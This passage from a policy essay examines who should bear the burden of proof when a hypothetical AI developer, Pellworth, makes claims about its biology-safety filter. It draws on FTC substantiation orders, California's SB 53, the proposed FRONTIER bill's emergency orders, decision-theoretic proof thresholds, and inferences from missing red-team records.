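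In its final order, the FTC barred Workado from advertising the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the company must have this evidence when it makes a claim and must keep its test data. Workado must also notify customers of the settlement and send annual compliance reports to the FTC for four years.

Under this rule, the AI Office wouldn't need to test Tarnbrook's filter. It would ask what evidence Pellworth had on 1 September for its claim to "meet the state of the art", and would find a test of a stricter filter and an admission in a memo that staff knew little about rivals. Pellworth would lose even if a common test later ranked it first.

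Pellworth would reply that "state of the art" is puffery, a boast too vague for anyone to rely on, and that American law doesn't require proof for puffery. That argument might succeed if the product were a toothbrush, but it is weaker for a biological safeguard. It also doesn't cover the statement that contractors found no universal jailbreak, which is specific enough to check.

The FTC's rule also leaves open how much evidence is enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), Crowell & Moring expects that evidence for AI performance claims will have to include information about testing and training, but says the standards are still developing. Workado's gap of 45 percentage points didn't require a fine judgement, but a regulator would have to make one about a filter that beats its rivals in one test and loses in another.

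Recent enforcement has mostly concerned ordinary commercial deception. The FTC proposed an order against Air AI that would ban earnings claims made without adequate substantiation. The order includes an $18 million judgment, of which the operators would pay $50,000 because they couldn't afford more. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". Krawiec, a lawyer at Skadden, reports that in December 2025 the agency set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr, partly because it considered the order unduly burdensome. None of these cases involves a safeguard claim by a frontier developer.

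### California's exception for honest mistakes

California's SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this exception among changes made to address opposition to the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

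Pellworth would have to satisfy both requirements. Its executives may have sincerely believed in their filter, but somebody loosened it two days before launch and nobody repeated the test. If the people who wrote the website knew this, it is hard to call the statement reasonable. If they didn't know, the regulator would have to decide whether they should have asked.

The statute doesn't specify who must prove good faith. Courts often require the party relying on an exception to prove it applies, which would make sense here because Pellworth has the emails. If the attorney general had to disprove good faith instead, a company would benefit from keeping no record of its reasons.

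The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER bill is more lenient, though it has the same exception. Its ban covers only statements that a developer "knowingly" makes in reports on new or substantially modified models, so it would not cover a careless falsehood on a website.

### Less proof for urgent measures

Regulators usually need less proof to stop something temporarily than to punish it. The Commission can order interim measures if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Pellworth would have no right to see the file until the Commission issued its preliminary findings, so it might have to withdraw its model without having read the evidence. The procedural regulation doesn't set an expiry date for interim measures, so the Commission should put one in each order.

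The July FRONTIER text has a more detailed emergency procedure, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose the secretary had ordered Pellworth on 30 September to stop answering detailed virology questions.

1. A preliminary determination would be enough to start. The secretary would first have to give Pellworth notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there was no time.
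2. Pellworth would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary 30 days after that to decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order.
3. The order would lapse by 14 November unless the secretary replaced it with a final one, based on a written finding that set out the facts and reasons.
4. A final order would last 90 days. To renew it, the secretary would need a new finding based on the facts at that time.
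5. Pellworth could then sue, but the court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules, which let an agency suspend a supplier during an investigation, define the phrase as enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that meaning, the secretary could act on much less than a 50 percent probability.

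"Imminent" is also an easier standard to meet than the word suggests. The bill defines it as a present or impending catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material *risk* of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The secretary wouldn't have to show that anyone was planning an attack. But risk from information that people can already find elsewhere in a similar form doesn't count, so Pellworth could argue that the 41 answers were all in textbooks. The bill doesn't make clear who would have to prove that.

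The secretary could limit the risk of a mistake by drafting the order narrowly. The bill allows restrictions on particular uses and restrictions that depend on whether a specified safeguard is in place. An order that applied only until the template stopped working could have ended soon after the 9 October repair. Pellworth could also apply to have the order lifted, and the secretary would have 14 days to answer.

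Anthropic circulated a different proposal in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), it would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. The two texts describe the danger in almost the same words, but the July FRONTIER text would keep the model off the market during the legal dispute, while Anthropic's draft would presumably let it stay on sale until the government persuaded a judge. If a dangerous jailbreak is already circulating, that delay could matter more than the wording of the standard.

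| Measure | Who must prove it | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| EU interim measures | Commission | Prima facie infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage |
| EU fine | Commission, on the competition-law model | An infringement, on evidence that survives court review |
| FRONTIER provisional order | Commerce secretary | "Adequate evidence", if the developer asks for a hearing |
| FRONTIER final order | Commerce secretary | A reasoned written finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
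| Block under Anthropic's draft | Government | Imminent catastrophic risk, to a court |
| Lawsuit against a licensed verifier under FRONTIER | Injured person or their representative | Wilful misconduct that caused the injury, by "clear and convincing" evidence |

The bill reverses the burden of proof in one case. A verifier that approved an inadequately protected model can keep its licence only if it shows that it gave the right advice and the developer ignored it.

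### Where the threshold comes from

*Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968), by the law professor John Kaplan, sets out the rationale for the differences in the table. Its example is a criminal trial, but the reasoning also applies to safeguards.

Suppose a regulator must either accept a safeguard or reject it, and believes with probability p that it is sound. Accepting a weak safeguard costs A, and rejecting a sound one costs B. Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of accepting is then (1 − p)A, because the decision is wrong only if the safeguard is weak, and the expected cost of rejecting is pB. The regulator should accept when

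(1 − p)A < pB, which is the same as p > A/(A + B)

If accepting a weak safeguard is as bad as rejecting an adequate one, the threshold for acceptance is a 50 percent probability that the safeguard is adequate. If accepting a weak safeguard is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

When a regulator considers a fine, it can make two mistakes: punishing an innocent company or letting a guilty one off. Many lawyers would say the first is worse. If it is ten times worse, the regulator should be 91 percent sure of guilt before it fines anyone. For simplicity, suppose that selling a weak filter is the infringement, and that accepting a weak filter is ten times worse than refusing a good one. The regulator should then refuse Pellworth's filter if there is more than a 9 percent chance that it is weak, but fine Pellworth only if that chance exceeds 91 percent. Between those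 two figures, it should refuse the filter without fining the company.

A regulator has to estimate the probability p, and a single clean test may raise it less than people expect. Suppose one filter in ten is sound, and a red team finds a hole in 80 percent of weak filters and never reports a hole that isn't there. After one clean test, the filter has only a 36 percent chance of being sound. After two the chance is 74 percent, and after three it is 93 percent, just above the threshold. If the three teams all use the same techniques, the second and third tests add much less.

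The formula also assumes that the regulator has only two options. Suppose it can also restrict biology answers, and set B at 1 and A at 10. Restricting causes a loss of 0.2 if the filter is sound, because some researchers lose a useful tool, and 1 if it is weak, because some danger remains. The best choice is then to reject the filter if p, the chance that it is sound, is below 56 percent, restrict the answers if p is between 56 and 98 percent, and accept the filter above that. This low-loss middle option makes full acceptance harder to justify. The regulator can also order another test, which is often a good choice when p is near a threshold and the test takes only a week.

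Nobody knows A, either. If it could be anywhere between one and a hundred times B, the threshold could be anywhere between 50 and 99 percent. Adding the two harms together also hides the fact that they fall on different people. A blocked drug researcher gains little from someone else being safer.

Kaplan's critics had broader objections. In *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), Laurence Tribe argued that numbers lead people to neglect considerations that are hard to measure, and that a legal system damages itself by announcing how many wrongful convictions it will tolerate. This is a serious objection to putting a figure on guilt, but it matters less for deciding whether to keep a filter in service, which engineers already do with numbers. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), Louis Kaplow pointed out that the formula covers only the consequences after people have acted, while a threshold also changes what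 they do beforehand. If the AI Office demands 91 percent, developers will test more before release, but some may also hold back safe and useful models. The best threshold could therefore be higher or lower than A/(A + B), depending on which effect is larger.

### Should developers carry the burden?

The argument for making developers prove their safeguards has four premises:

1. The developer holds the evidence.
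2. The developer made the claim, and chose to sell the model.
3. Wrongly accepting a weak safeguard may be catastrophic, while wrongly rejecting a sound one is usually just expensive.
4. If doubt remains, the side that could most easily have removed it, that invited others to rely on it, or whose error would do more harm should lose.

If all four hold, the developer should lose when the evidence runs out.

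The first premise holds for Pellworth's own filter but not for its rivals' filters. The Commission can demand Tarnbrook's records and Pellworth can't, so when the dispute is about how the filters compare, this premise favours putting the burden on the Commission. Pellworth could also resist the burden for its own filter by borrowing an argument from *AH Ltd*, where defence counsel said that inspectors' powers were already strong enough to establish the facts. The Commission can get any evidence Pellworth has, but it can't get results from a test Pellworth never ran, and only a burden on the developer gives Pellworth a reason to run that test in time.

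The second premise fills the gap in the argument about the comparison. Pellworth chose to write "meet the state of the art" on its website, and a company that compares itself with others should have a basis for doing so. The premise gives less support on adequacy, because the law requires developers to assess and report on their safeguards. On adequacy, the argument has to rest on the choice to sell the model at all, as it did in *Davies*.

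The third premise, protection, justifies restricting a model on weak evidence, but a fine imposed months later can help prevent a catastrophe only by making other developers more careful. If A is large enough, the premise also pushes the threshold toward 100 percent, and no developer could ever release anything. A regulator that relies on this premise therefore has to count the model's benefits too.

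Defendants' lawyers object most to the loss of the presumption of innocence. The judges in *Davies* admitted that under section 40 a defendant "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists". For example, a jury must convict even if it thinks there is a 45 percent chance that nothing more was practicable. A judge quoted in CMS's *Health and safety prosecutions* could not see "any pressing social need to reverse the normal rules". In *AH Ltd*, counsel said that prosecutors still have to prove dangerous driving, even though road accidents injured 160,597 people in 2018.

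The Court of Appeal mostly didn't address these points, because the House of Lords' approval of *Davies* bound it. So its ruling is good authority on what British law is, but weaker evidence that the law is right. Individuals can now go to prison for up to two years under the Act, which they couldn't when the court decided *Davies*. An AI Act fine falls on a company and isn't a criminal conviction, so the objection has less force in Pellworth's case, though it still has some because EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to competition fines.

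Developers also complain that they would have to prove a negative. They would if the rule required proof that no jailbreak exists, but not if it required proof only that the safeguard withstands a stated amount of skilled attack. When adequacy is disputed, the office can name a precaution, such as keeping the threshold at 0.60, and Pellworth can then explain with evidence why it was impracticable or wouldn't have helped. Pellworth would then have to address only the few measures the office named, rather than every measure anyone could imagine.

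The cost of testing is a problem for small firms, though perhaps not for many frontier developers. Five red teams working 200 hours each, at a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, would cost $200,000. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.004 percent for one earning $5 billion. The FRONTIER bill's duties for "large" developers would begin only at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and a company that has spent $1 billion can afford the test. SB 53 applies its ban on misleading statements to frontier developers of any size, so cost is a bigger problem for small developers under that law. A shared test, run by a public body, would help them more than a lower standard of proof, because a small company's filter can leak the same procedure as a large company's.

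These arguments support splitting the burden of proof. Pellworth should have to prove its claim about the state of the art and, if it wants to keep offering detailed biology answers, that its protection is adequate. The Commission should have to prove an infringement before it imposes a fine. It can easily do so for the 48-hour promise, because Pellworth's own version history shows no change before 9 October. If Pellworth says it restricted some accounts in the meantime, it should have to produce the record.

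### When records are missing

If attempts 2,611 to 2,790 from the contractors' August log are never found, the office will want to know whether it can assume they contained something bad.

How strongly a gap in Pellworth's records suggests an embarrassing result depends on how often harmless records disappear. Suppose that, before considering the gap, the office would have put the chance that the missing stretch contained an embarrassing result at 20 percent. If half of all embarrassing stretches go missing and only 2 percent of harmless ones do, the gap raises that chance to 86 percent. If Pellworth is disorganised and also loses 20 percent of its harmless stretches, the gap raises it to only 38 percent. The office should therefore check whether Pellworth has similar gaps in records that nobody had a reason to hide.

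Courts also consider why the record is missing. Under the US federal rule on lost electronic evidence, a judge may presume that the material was unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. For careless losses, the judge may do only what is needed to repair the harm. The EU's 2026 procedural regulation has no rule on presuming what a missing document contained. The Commission can fine a provider for incomplete answers to a formal request, but a fine doesn't establish what happened in August. The office could reasonably let its inference depend on why the record is missing.

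| Why the record is missing | Invented example | What the office could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Routine deletion before anyone expected a dispute | Pellworth deleted a rejected filter in July | Nothing |
| Careless loss after a dispute was likely | Pellworth kept its 30-day deletion running after 28 September | The lost conversations were at the worse end of what other records allow |
| Deliberate destruction | An engineer wipes build 4.0 after the office asks for it | The filter would have failed the test that the office wanted to run |
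| Someone else lost it | Tarnbrook deleted its September filter | Nothing against Pellworth |

Deletion required by privacy law belongs with the first row. An unexplained refusal to hand over an existing record should support much the same inference as destroying it, but the office should first use its powers to get the record.

The office should also infer from a missing record only what that record could have shown. The lost attempts might have included a universal jailbreak, so their absence can count against Pellworth's statement that the contractors found none. Their absence is not evidence that Tarnbrook's filter was better, because the contractors never attacked it. Before inferring anything, the office should ask the contractors, who may remember that afternoon or have their own notes.

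Drawing inferences against developers that lost records favors developers that never kept any. If a developer never logs the requests its filters let through, the regulator has no lost record to draw an inference from, while a rival that logged everything and lost a week of logs looks guilty. Placing the burden of persuasion on the developer corrects this, because a company without the log can't prove how its filters performed, whatever its reason for not keeping one.
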